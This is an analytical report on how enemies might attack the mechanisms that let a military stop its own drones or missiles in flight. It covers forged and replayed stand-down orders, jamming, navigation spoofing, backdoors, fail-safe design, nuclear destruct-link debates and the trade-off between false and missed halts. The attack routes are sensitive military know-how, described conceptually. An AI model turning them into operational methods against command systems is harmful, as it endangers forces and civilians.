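# Enemy attacks on military halt mechanisms: forged stand-down orders, jamming and backdoors

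## What a military halt mechanism is and how an enemy can attack it

A military halt mechanism lets an armed force stop its own weapons after sending them to attack. Commanders have long recalled patrols, turned bombers back and ordered guns to cease fire. With drones and other weapons that run on software, the order to stop now goes as data to a machine. An enemy who can imitate that data, block it, or set off the machine's own safety functions may end an attack without shooting anything down.

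In an illustrative case, a force of 400 attack drones begins an offensive at six in the morning. At 6.40, with 250 drones in the air, the command post receives a stand-down order, which requires it to stop attacking and bring all the drones home. The order may come from a government that has just agreed a ceasefire, or from a headquarters that has found a hospital on the target list, and ignoring either would be disastrous. It may also come from the enemy, who needs the drones gone for an hour. The commander has perhaps two minutes to check whether the order came from someone entitled to give it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it is current or a recording from last month's exercise. Even if the order is genuine, the commander still needs to know how many of the 250 drones will receive it and what the others will do.

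The United States is already gathering forces of this kind under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance that came out two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the new command.

### The parts of the mechanism

A halt order, which soldiers also call a stand-down order, is an instruction to a weapon or a force to stop attacking, return, land or disarm. The halt mechanism is everything that makes such an order work. It has four parts, which the order passes through in sequence.

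1. Somebody decides. Law and military rules entitle certain people to stop the force, and they need a way to make their decision known.
2. The order travels, by radio, satellite, cable or voice, and often through several relays.
3. The weapon, or the person controlling it, checks the order. Authentication is the check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it. Freshness is the property that an order is current, and neither a replay nor a delayed copy. An order can pass the first check and lack the second: a recording of last month's order is authentic in every bit.
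4. The weapon responds. It breaks off, circles, flies home, lands or disarms its warhead.

The fourth part can also act without the other three. Many drones have a built-in response to a lost link or a low battery, so a force can stop without receiving any order, genuine or forged. Engineers call a weapon fail-safe if it stops when something goes wrong, and fail-operational if it keeps working.

### Two errors

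A halt mechanism can fail in two ways. In a false halt, the force stops although nobody with the authority to stop it decided to. In a missed halt, someone with that authority gives a genuine halt order, but the force does not stop.

Most measures that make a drone less likely to miss a genuine halt order make it more likely to accept a false one, and vice versa. As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose that a halt order can reach a drone over separate, independent radio channels. Under enemy jamming, each channel delivers a genuine order with probability 0.9, and the enemy has a 0.05 chance of getting a false order accepted on each channel.

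| Rule for stopping | Missed halt | False halt |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, and its order suffices | 10% | 5% |
| Two channels, and both must carry the order | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two channels, and either suffices | 1% | 9.75% |
| Three channels, and any two must carry the order | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring a second confirmation to guard against forged orders cuts false halts twentyfold but nearly doubles missed halts. Accepting an order from either channel to guard against jamming has the reverse effect. Being stoppable and being resilient are in tension because whatever helps the rightful commander get through tends to help an impostor too.

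The last row of the table shows a partial solution, since both errors fall below their starting values. It requires a third radio on every drone and depends entirely on the channels failing separately. Three radios from one manufacturer, running the same code and holding the same secret key, may amount to a single channel against an enemy who has found a shared flaw or stolen the key.

The percentages also mean different things for a whole force. If jamming is patchy, a 10% rate of missed halts leaves about 25 of the 250 drones still flying. A forged order that works on one receiver will probably work on every receiver of the same type, so a 5% rate of false halts is better read as the whole force stopping at once in one offensive out of twenty. The same receiver also has to serve in situations that call for different balances between the two errors. A false halt may lose the battle if it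 comes in the first hour of an offensive, and a missed halt may restart the war on the evening of a ceasefire.

The Pentagon faced this tension before drones became common, with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the weapon passed its tests, but defence leaders worried that it might strike the wrong target, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have added cost and "new operational vulnerabilities", and the Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

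### Routes of attack

An enemy can go after any of the four parts.

| Route | What the enemy does | Error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Makes a new order that the receiver accepts as genuine | False halt |
| Replay | Records a genuine order and sends it again later | False halt |
| Delay | Holds a genuine order back | Missed halt while the order is held; false halt if it arrives after commanders have cancelled it |
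| Jamming | Drowns the radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot read it | Missed halt; false halt if the weapon stops on losing its link |
| False navigation signals | Imitates a navigation satellite, so that the weapon computes a wrong position | False halt if the weapon lands or turns back; missed halt if it has orders to return and cannot find home |
| Backdoor | Uses a hidden way into a device or program to control or disable it | Either |
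| Pressure on a supplier | Threatens, persuades or buys a company whose service the force needs | Usually false halt; missed halt if the company's network carries the order |
| Feigned surrender | Pretends to give up, so that the attacker holds fire | False halt |

Spoofing is sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one, most commonly a false satellite navigation signal. A backdoor may be in software or in a chip. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. Pressure on a supplier needs no technical attack, because the company may already be able to cut off the service, as SpaceX can with Starlink, its commercial satellite internet service, which Ukraine's forces use. Feigned surrender can deceive the people who decide whether to halt, or software that recognises white flags and raised hands. If the enemy uses the pause to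 kill, injure or capture people, it commits perfidy, the war crime of inviting trust in legal protection and then betraying it to do such harm.

Jamming is a particular concern because it is simple. Forging a well-protected order may take years of work to break the codes, while jamming requires only a strong enough transmitter in the right place. If a weapon is designed to stop when its link goes silent, an enemy can therefore halt it by jamming the link.

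An enemy under attack can cause a missed halt, often as a by-product of jamming. When the defender jams every frequency to cut the drones off from their pilots, it also blocks the halt order. A faction may also block the order deliberately, because it wants a ceasefire to fail or wants the attacker to be blamed for a massacre. The ability to cause a false halt reliably would matter even before a war began, because a side that could freeze its opponent's drones for one hour would have a first-strike incentive, meaning it would expect an advantage from attacking before it is attacked.

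### What autonomy changes

Weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator may give the enemy more openings. Vignard made this case in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Vignard argued that anything that runs on software is open to attack or manipulation, and that autonomy needs more capable software. One flaw may recur in every weapon of the same class. It may also go unnoticed for longer, because operators are further from the weapon in space and time and interact with it less. An attacker could plant an exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw, and leave it dormant until it is needed.

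The evidence for this came mostly from ordinary weapons. Vignard cited a 2014 review by Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who found that nearly all the systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. It is reasonable to infer that autonomous weapons are vulnerable too, since autonomy doesn't remove the flaws that ordinary weapons already have. Vignard also noted that varying the software across a force, the obvious remedy, keeps one flaw from stopping every weapon but makes it harder for the weapons to work together.

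Autonomy, however, can make a weapon less vulnerable to jamming. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes the V2U, a Russian munition that can operate where the enemy denies radio control and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. Jamming does little to stop such weapons, but their own side cannot send them a halt order while the link is down. Vignard's claim therefore applies to hidden flaws but not to jamming. A designer who removes the link to prevent jamming still has to contend with hidden flaws, and loses the usual means of stopping a weapon that has gone wrong.

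### What official policy requires

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), covers both halting weapons and protecting them from interference. Military AI must be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. The armed services must also monitor changes that call for new tests, to stay confident that their weapons "resist interference by unauthorized parties". The directive's first version, from November 2012, already listed degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted within days of its release.

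The directive helps the commander in the opening case less than it seems to. Its duty to disengage or deactivate applies to weapons that misbehave, but the 250 drones are doing what their operators intended, and the commander has a different reason to stop them. The directive also doesn't cover unarmed platforms, such as an unarmed aircraft that relays the halt order. Nor does it require that a human be able to intervene throughout an attack, although the 2012 text was commonly misread that way, as CNAS pointed out. The 2023 text keeps the same looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

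The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though it has no legal force. The declaration follows the directive closely here, and its safeguards include the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system.

The directive is due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. An opinion article published in the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the new text as forthcoming. Anyone designing a system to comply with the directive should check whether a successor to the 2023 version is in force.

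The memorandum also sets two requirements in a single paragraph that are in tension. Military AI must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, yet agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable or degrade it. The second requirement is a sensible aim, but designers cannot guarantee it if Vignard is right that no weapon system is likely ever to be completely invulnerable. Somebody else may learn to use any switch that the government can use. Designers can make that unlikely and state how unlikely it is.

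The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write into law "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" weapons that show unintended or illegal behaviour, together with the directive's language on outside interference. A weapon that no operator continuously monitors could be exempted if the Secretary of Defense finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notifies the defence committees, and hears no objection within 30 days.

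Much of that bill went into the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act in June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The House version was less detailed, and Liang thought final passage uncertain. "Fail-safe" here appears to mean that a human can take over. For a distant drone, that requires a working communications link, which an enemy can jam. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check such weapons against adaptive adversaries, though the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

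Military AI projects do not always follow even the existing guidance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

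## Deciding whether a weapon should carry a remote halt

The Pentagon requires that its people be able to deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended ways. The United States deliberately gives its nuclear missiles no such control, so nobody can deactivate one after launch. Officers, engineers and arms controllers have argued over this choice for about sixty years. Their debate is the oldest full one on whether a weapon should carry a remote halt, and drone designers face most of the same arguments.

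### Why test missiles can be destroyed in flight and operational ones cannot

The United States could recall its bombers. In a 1958 paper now in the State Department's historical series, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force's chief of staff wrote that early-warning radars would sometimes report false targets, and that missiles launched on a false alarm "could not be turned back". Bombers could take off at once and come home if the alarm proved false. Under this "Fail Safe" arrangement, a crew flew to a set point and went no further without an order to attack. Soviet jamming could therefore, in principle, have stopped an attack by blocking that order.

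Engineers also knew how to stop a missile in flight. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes the command-destruct mechanism on test missiles, which lets a safety officer set off explosives on the airframe by radio if the missile strays. It works late in a flight as well as early. In 1986 the Air Force blew up an unarmed Minuteman 3 "well into the missile's 30-minute test flight", according to the Associated Press report *AF Destroys Missile During Test*. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put the mechanism on operational missiles. By Schlosser's account, SAC feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight.

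A second version of the refusal is attributed to General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, quote his warning that a recall or self-destruct device "would create a fail-disable potential" for agents with the right knowledge to "dud" the weapon. They take the words from Schlosser's book and give no date or document. The warning may date from the 1961 safety review of the Minuteman missile, since the file index in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) lists a SAC message of 9 December 1961 about the effect of the committee's changes. But the index gives only the message's subject, so the connection is a guess, and the quotation rests on Schlosser's authority. Power seems to have had traitors and spies in mind, which adds to SAC's better-known fear that an enemy with a transmitter could detonate the weapon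 in midflight.

American controls act before launch instead. The best known is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Schlosser recounts that in an early version, two custodians each knew only two digits of a four-digit code. The armed services opposed even these locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that one device could not be expected to make weapons both safer and quicker to use, but the Kennedy administration had the locks developed anyway. For Minuteman, the Fletcher committee recommended a system, independent of the launch network, that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived.

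Strategic Air Command (SAC) may have quietly bypassed the locks on its Minuteman missiles. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, an online forum post, quotes the former launch officer Bruce Blair, who told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary of the 1960s, that SAC had set the locks to all zeros. McNamara, who had personally overseen their installation, was "absolutely shocked and outraged". If Blair's account is right, the designer of a safety device has to persuade its operators as well as the people who order it.

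### Frankel's proposal

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the fullest case for a halt after launch in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He proposed dealing with accidental and unauthorised launches through a "destructive action link" that would work in five steps.

1. Infrared satellites, radar or sensors near the silo detect the launch. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites, so each would carry a small transmitter to announce its launch.
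2. Someone decides whether to destroy the missile. Only those who may order a launch may order destruction, and if the authority to launch passes down the chain of command in a crisis, the authority to destroy passes down with it. At every lower level, different people handle the two functions.
3. A control centre sends a destruct code by satellite, because the curve of the Earth blocks a direct signal. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit would cover most flight paths.
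4. The missile compares the code with a random number stored on board. It listens only for a short window and allows only a few tries.
5. An explosion destroys the warhead in space, and the owner tells the target country when and where to look.

The radio link would need little power. Frankel assumed 50 different codes of 32 bits, each sent six times, and a receiver that listens for a total of one minute out of ten. That makes 9,600 bits in 60 seconds, or 160 bits per second, which a satellite could transmit with at most 12 watts. Sending separate codes to 400 missiles in the same time would take eight times as many bits and about eight times the power, still under 100 watts. The main costs would be satellites and rebuilding re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry the warheads.

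Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper and simpler than blowing it up, but the target country could not see that it had happened and might retaliate against a dud. Even a conventional explosion might be a fake, so Frankel considered setting off the warhead itself at very low yield, near the top of its arc, where satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar would pick it up, and broadcast its change of course. Similarly, a drone that visibly turns back gives the enemy a reason to hold fire, which it would not do by merely disarming itself.

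### Guessing a code and stealing one

Frankel's first line of defence was that an enemy could not guess the code. A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile allows *n* tries among *N* values, the chance of a correct guess is *n/N*:

100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.000000023

That is about 2 in 100 million, well within Frankel's figure of "much less" than one in a million. Even without a limit on tries, the slow link would protect the missile almost as well. At 160 bits per second, each guess takes a fifth of a second, so an attacker could make 3,000 guesses in ten minutes, with about a 7 in 10 million chance of success.

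Each missile needs its own code, though. Suppose, as an illustration, that an enemy broadcasts 100 guesses to 400 missiles with 400 different codes. The chance of hitting any of them is about 1 in 100,000, and a lucky guess costs the owner one missile. If all 400 shared a code, the enemy's chance would fall back to 2 in 100 million, but success would destroy the whole force. Worse, the owner could never safely use a shared code on a single stray missile, since anyone listening could record it and send it to the rest. (Modern authentication avoids this by making the valid signal different for every message.)

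None of this addresses Power's worry, because an enemy who has stolen the codes needs only one try. If the chance that an enemy has stolen them is 1 in 1,000, again as an illustration, theft is over 40,000 times as likely to work as 100 guesses, and a longer code doesn't reduce the chance of theft. Theft was also a realistic concern. The Fletcher committee found that Minuteman launch centres and silos handled codes inconsistently, and it wanted decoders that would erase their codes as soon as anyone got inside the equipment.

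Frankel took espionage seriously and answered it in stages. Missile fields already guard launch codes, and a spy at one field could compromise only a small part of the force. The danger grows higher up the chain of command, where more codes collect in one place. Frankel would therefore store them in groups at separate hardened centres, or split each code so that no single centre held all of it. A split code need not be fragile, because the missile can accept any two pieces out of three. Suppose that an enemy has a 1% chance of robbing each centre and that each centre has a 90% chance of getting its piece through. These figures are illustrative:

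| Arrangement | Enemy obtains the code | Owner can send the code |
|---|---|---|
| One centre holds the whole code | 1% | 90% |
| Two centres, both needed | 0.01% | 81% |
| Three centres, any two suffice | 0.03% | 97% |

The improvement holds only if an enemy has to steal from each centre separately. One spy among the people who generate the codes or build the receivers could bypass all three. Frankel conceded that nothing could reduce the probability of espionage to zero, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, on why this mattered politically: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

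### The disable code

To make that assurance possible, Frankel added a second secret number, a disable code. The missile would obey the destruct code in peace and in a crisis. Once the leadership had irrevocably decided on an attack, it could send the disable code, either after launch or hours beforehand. The missile would then permanently ignore the destruct code, so stolen copies would no longer work.

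This is an ingenious answer to SAC, but after the disable code arrives, nobody can stop the missile, even if the decision to attack was a mistake or the enemy has just offered terms. An enemy with stolen destruct codes would also try to use them between launch and disabling, or would jam the disable code to gain more time. Sending the disable code while the missiles are still in their silos closes that gap but lengthens the period in which no remote halt is possible.

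Frankel designed the system to guard against rogue launchers, but anyone who fired a missile without authority would gain from sending the disable code immediately. Frankel proposed keeping disable codes high in the chain of command even when launch codes had passed to a lower level. That should stop a mutinous crew, but not a mistaken or unhinged leader, who would hold both codes. The disable code is also a second secret to protect. Someone who stole the destruct code could cause a false halt, and someone who stole the disable code could block a legitimate one.

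Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting the system on national security grounds. The argument supports only the narrower claim that stolen codes need not ruin a deliberate attack, provided the disable code reaches every missile before the thief uses them.

Frankel made an exception for launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Leaders would hold back the disable code, giving them about 20 more minutes to discover a false alarm. He thought the extra minutes would make the threat more credible and so deter a first strike. Officials had long known the danger of launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, arms control director Fred Ikle called it "accident prone", while Henry Kissinger preferred to keep Moscow guessing about American policy, according to the National Security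 Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013).

Remote halts might also tempt a president to launch as a bluff. Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history gave little reason to expect this, but that is weak evidence, because no president in those years had a missile that could be stopped after launch. The other side can also launch on warning too. If it sees missiles rising and fires back within ten minutes, destroying the first missiles in the fifteenth minute does not stop the ones fired in reply.

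### Commanders, diplomats and later advocates

The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted were "implacably opposed" to PALs and extremely uncomfortable with destruct links, mainly because extra parts could make a weapon more complicated and less reliable. If they had to choose, they leaned towards the destruct link, which lets a commander fire and leaves any reversal to somebody else, whereas a PAL can prevent the commander from firing. American naval weapons had no PALs in 1990, so Frankel hoped that this preference might help break the deadlock. The Navy's position has since changed, and War on the Rocks now lists submarine-launched missiles among the weapons with PALs. The concern about reliability still applies to any remote halt, because a faulty receiver can stop a weapon even when no enemy has interfered with it.

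Frankel also made a legal argument from the 1971 Accidents Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of dangerous nuclear incidents. Article 2 adds that after an accident the weapon's owner will make "every effort to take necessary measures to render harmless or destroy such weapon". Frankel found it remarkable that the United States had signed this and then built no way to disable or destroy one of its own missiles in flight. Searches of Air Force and contractors' archives and conversations with former officials such as McNamara and Bundy turned up no official study of the question. The text gives his argument some support, but a promise to make every effort in an emergency does not clearly require installing equipment beforehand. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, described the duty as one of "every feasible effort", and SAC's case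 against a destruct link was that a safe one was not feasible.

Proposals for a remote halt on nuclear missiles have recurred. In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries put self-destruct devices on their missiles, so that an owner could destroy one launched by "a renegade colonel or a group of terrorists" (StrategyPage, 2001). The main argument for the idea since 2020 comes from John Allen, a retired Marine general who commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Peter Levin, who heads a technology company. They want Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, to carry a secure one-way link for an abort order. Controllers could reach the missile during its five-minute boost and the 20 to 25 minutes of its arc through space. Hot ionised gas would then block radio during re-entry, leaving perhaps a few seconds to reach the missile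 before detonation.

Allen and Levin argue that officials have "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now protect such a link. They are persuasive on forged signals, though Frankel had already treated those as the easier half of the problem. Their most useful addition is that crews could load the codes immediately before launch, which leaves a spy much less time to steal them. But the people loading the codes may be the ones making an unauthorised launch. Allen and Levin also acknowledge that the scheme assumes nobody has tampered with the electronics.

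Their purpose is also wider than Frankel's. They would let a president abort an attack after "accident or reconciliation", and a reconciliation can follow a fully authorised launch. Frankel's disable code would prevent the president from aborting such a launch. A designer who wants to be able to call off a deliberate attack must keep the halt working throughout it, and so must accept some risk from stolen codes.

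### What a halt is worth, to whom and when

SAC and Frankel were partly answering different questions. SAC asked what a destruct link would do to a retaliatory strike in an all-out war, when a false halt could cost the United States its deterrent. Frankel asked what it would do for a stray missile in peacetime, when a false halt would cost almost nothing because no authorised missile would be flying. Each had a good case for the phase of conflict that mattered to them. For a drone force the phases look roughly like this:

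| Phase | Value of a genuine halt to the owner | Cost of a false halt to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | High: stops an accidental or unauthorised attack | Close to nothing |
| Crisis | High: stops a launch on bad information, if the enemy has not yet replied | Moderate: may leave the force exposed |
| Offensive | Usually low, but high if the target turns out to be a hospital | High: may lose the battle |
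| Ceasefire | Very high: lets the government keep its word | Low: the force is stopping anyway |

A remote halt is worth having in a given phase if the chance that the commander will need it, times the chance that it works, times the harm it prevents, exceeds the chance of a false halt times the harm a false halt does. As an illustration, assume a 90% chance that a genuine order gets through and a 5% chance of a false halt. In the first hour of an offensive, with a 1% chance that the commander needs to stop, the halt is worth having only if carrying on would do more than five and a half times the harm of a false halt. On the evening of a ceasefire, with a 95% chance of needing it, the halt is worth having even if carrying on would do only a seventeenth of the harm of a false halt. The chance of a false halt is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. SAC treated the equivalent risk as intolerable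 and Frankel treated it as negligible, but neither had measured it.

The risks and benefits of a remote halt also differ by party. A false halt harms the weapon's owner, and the crew has to deal with the extra complexity. The target gains from any halt, genuine or false. Frankel noticed that each side therefore benefits if the other installs the device, and suggested that Washington and Moscow share the relay satellites, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package. An owner that considers only its own risks will tend to leave the halt out unless it gets something in return.

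A missile's flight lasts half an hour, so a disable code sent at launch prevents a halt for no longer than that. A drone campaign can last for months, and a permanent disable code sent on the first morning would leave the government unable to stop those drones when it agreed a ceasefire. A drone designer who borrows Frankel's idea should therefore make the disabling expire after a few hours. Stolen halt codes would then become usable again, but a false halt may do far less harm by that time than at the start of the attack.

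## Choosing what a weapon does when the order is missing or doubtful

A drone that can be halted remotely may lose its link halfway through an attack, or receive an order that passes some checks and fails others. Nobody can send it instructions once the link is gone, so its designers have to decide before takeoff how it will respond.

### Trains that stop and aircraft that cannot

The railway air brake is the classic fail-safe design. A pipe carries compressed air along the train. Full pressure in the pipe fills a reservoir on each car and holds the brakes off. When the pressure drops, each car applies its brakes with the air in its reservoir, so a burst pipe stops the train even if the driver does nothing.

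An airliner has no such safe state. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electric signals replace the cables that move the control surfaces. The Boeing 777 was the first American-built airliner to rely on these signals completely, according to IEEE Spectrum (1995). If the signals stopped, the pilots would lose control, so engineers add spare channels to make the system fail-operational. With four channels and a suitable way of comparing them, the controls can keep working after any two channels fail.

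Engineers choosing between these designs usually ask how often a fault will happen by chance. But an enemy can cause the fault deliberately, at a chosen moment and without breaking into any system, for instance by jamming a drone that lands when its link fails. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), another CNAS paper, uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour in this way.

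Railways already have this problem. A radio-stop signal can halt Polish trains remotely, and Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on one day that August. Two days earlier, police had arrested two men, one a serving police officer, over similar signals. American trains have a related weakness in the radio link to the device on the last car. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, a 2025 advisory from the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, weak authentication could let an attacker send brake commands that stop a train suddenly or make the brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attack.

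A fail-safe network can also halt itself. On 23 June 2026, Germany's railway held every train in the country at a station because its digital radio system had failed, according to the Associated Press' *Trains halted across Germany because of communication system problem* (2026). ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* (2026) reported that workers had caused the failure while replacing a component. Stopping was still the right response for a railway, unlike for a drone force in the middle of an offensive, because it only delayed passengers.

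### Halting on an order and halting on silence

The air brake works on a continue signal. Pressure in the pipe lets the train roll, and the train stops when the pressure goes. A drone can work the same way, attacking only as long as it keeps receiving a regular signal to continue. The alternative is a drone that attacks until it receives an order to stop. The two designs have opposite weaknesses:

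| What the enemy does | Drone halts on an order | Drone halts on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Jams the link | Missed halt | False halt |
| Forges or replays the signal | False halt | Missed halt |

An enemy with a strong transmitter but no codes can stop drones that halt on silence by jamming their continue signal. If the enemy has stolen the codes, drones that halt on an order are easier to stop, because one forged message is enough. Halting on silence makes it harder to keep a drone attacking against its owner's wishes, since a forger has to imitate the continue signal for as long as the attack lasts. It is therefore the better design for a ceasefire that some faction wants to wreck, while halting on an order is better for an offensive.

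If the drone halts on silence, its designers must also decide how long the silence must last before it halts. Suppose a drone is due to receive a continue signal every minute for an hour, and ordinary interference blocks 30% of the signals at random.

| Drone stops after | Chance of a false halt in the hour from interference alone | Jamming needed to force a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 missed signals | 69% | about 3 minutes |
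| 5 missed signals | 9% | about 5 minutes |
| 10 missed signals | 0.02% | about 10 minutes |

Waiting longer works very well against random interference, although the percentages in the table are optimistic because real interference comes in bursts. It helps much less against an enemy, who only has to leave the jammer on for another seven minutes. It also delays a genuine halt, since a commander who stops sending the signal has to wait just as long for the drone to respond.

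Some halts must take effect in less than a minute. Scharre retells how, during the Kosovo air campaign in April 1999, an American crew was using a bomb's infrared camera to steer it towards a suspected Serbian radar. The picture cleared 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Only an explicit command over a working link can stop a weapon that late. A designer may therefore want the weapon to halt immediately when ordered and also to halt by default if it loses the signal, while accepting that jamming can trigger the default.

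### The always/never dilemma and Perimeter

Nuclear planners met the same problem earlier. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a U.S. Senate committee, the political scientist Feaver (2017) called it the always/never dilemma. A country must always be able to strike when its leaders order it, or an enemy will be tempted to strike first. It must also never suffer an accidental or unauthorised detonation. Measures that serve one aim can weaken the other. For example, if junior commanders can fire on their own authority, the country can still strike back after its president is killed, but a confused or disloyal officer may start a war. In an essay for the Dutch think tank HCSS, Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate this authority early in a crisis.

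A false halt is a failure of "always", and a missed halt resembles a failure of "never". Feaver warned that some safety features could make a nuclear force "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe", and a drone force that lands whenever the enemy jams it has the same defect. The comparison is loose because a nuclear missile normally stays idle unless someone orders a launch. A drone in the middle of an attack is already doing harm, so somebody has to decide whether it should stop when no orders arrive.

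Feaver thought the best balance depends on the strategic situation and the technology. He also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about. The all-zero Minuteman codes were one such workaround, if Blair's account is right. A drone unit that loses aircraft every day to a three-minute timeout will probably find a way to extend it to thirty minutes.

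The Soviet Union had to consider that an absence of orders might mean its leaders were dead. Its Perimeter system used rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missiles in their silos, in case an attack had destroyed the other communication links. Accounts differ on how much control people would have had over those orders.

Blair (1993) based his newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. He described a system that could order a launch with little human involvement. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a message activating a radio station near Moscow. If equipment there detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the General Staff, it would generate a launch order with unlock codes and send it to the rockets. A small team had to carry out some mechanical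 procedures, but the rest was automatic. Blair wrote that the Soviets had exercised the system on 13 November 1984, when a communications rocket relayed a launch order from space to a missile that then flew towards Kamchatka.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees about the automation. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) published a 1985 Central Committee document in which Oleg Belyakov, the head of its military industry department, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a reserve command post could have ordered a launch only if the leadership had sent a preliminary command and the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command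 post were gone. Outsiders don't know how much freedom the post's operators had, but Podvig concludes that the system never ran in an automatic mode and that someone would still have had to assess the situation.

Podvig's argument is more convincing, because Belyakov is unlikely to have lobbied in 1985 for a system that the armed forces had already tested in 1984. The exercise showed that a rocket could relay an order, which Podvig accepts, but not whether people at the station were free to withhold one.

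On either account, silence could lead to a launch only if there were also nuclear explosions and the leaders had already activated the arrangement. An enemy can cut a cable or jam a radio, but cannot easily imitate a nuclear explosion. Drone designers can also use a second sign that helps to explain the silence. A drone might treat silence on a noisy channel as probable jamming and fight on, but treat silence on a clear channel as a probable halt. This method fails on the evening of a ceasefire, when a faction that wants the fighting to continue would jam the channel to keep the drones fighting.

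### When to obey a doubtful order

Receiving a suspicious order is a different problem from receiving none, and a short calculation helps with it. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, C_false the harm from a false halt, and C_missed the harm from a missed one.

- Obeying does harm only if the order is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false.
- Ignoring the order does harm only if it is genuine, so its expected cost is *p* × C_missed.

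Obeying is better when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_missed, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If obeying a forged halt order would do as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the commander should obey any order that is more likely genuine than not. If obeying a forged order would do four times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the order must be at least 80% likely to be genuine. If ignoring a genuine order would do 19 times as much harm as obeying a forged one, 5% is enough.

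The value of *p* depends partly on how often the enemy tries to forge an order. Suppose that a forged order has a 5% chance of passing the receiver's checks and that genuine orders always pass. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 hours of each kind.

| Situation | Genuine orders | Forgeries attempted | Forgeries that pass | *p* | Needed to obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 95% | 50% |
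| First hour of an offensive | 10 | 500 | 25 | 29% | 80% |
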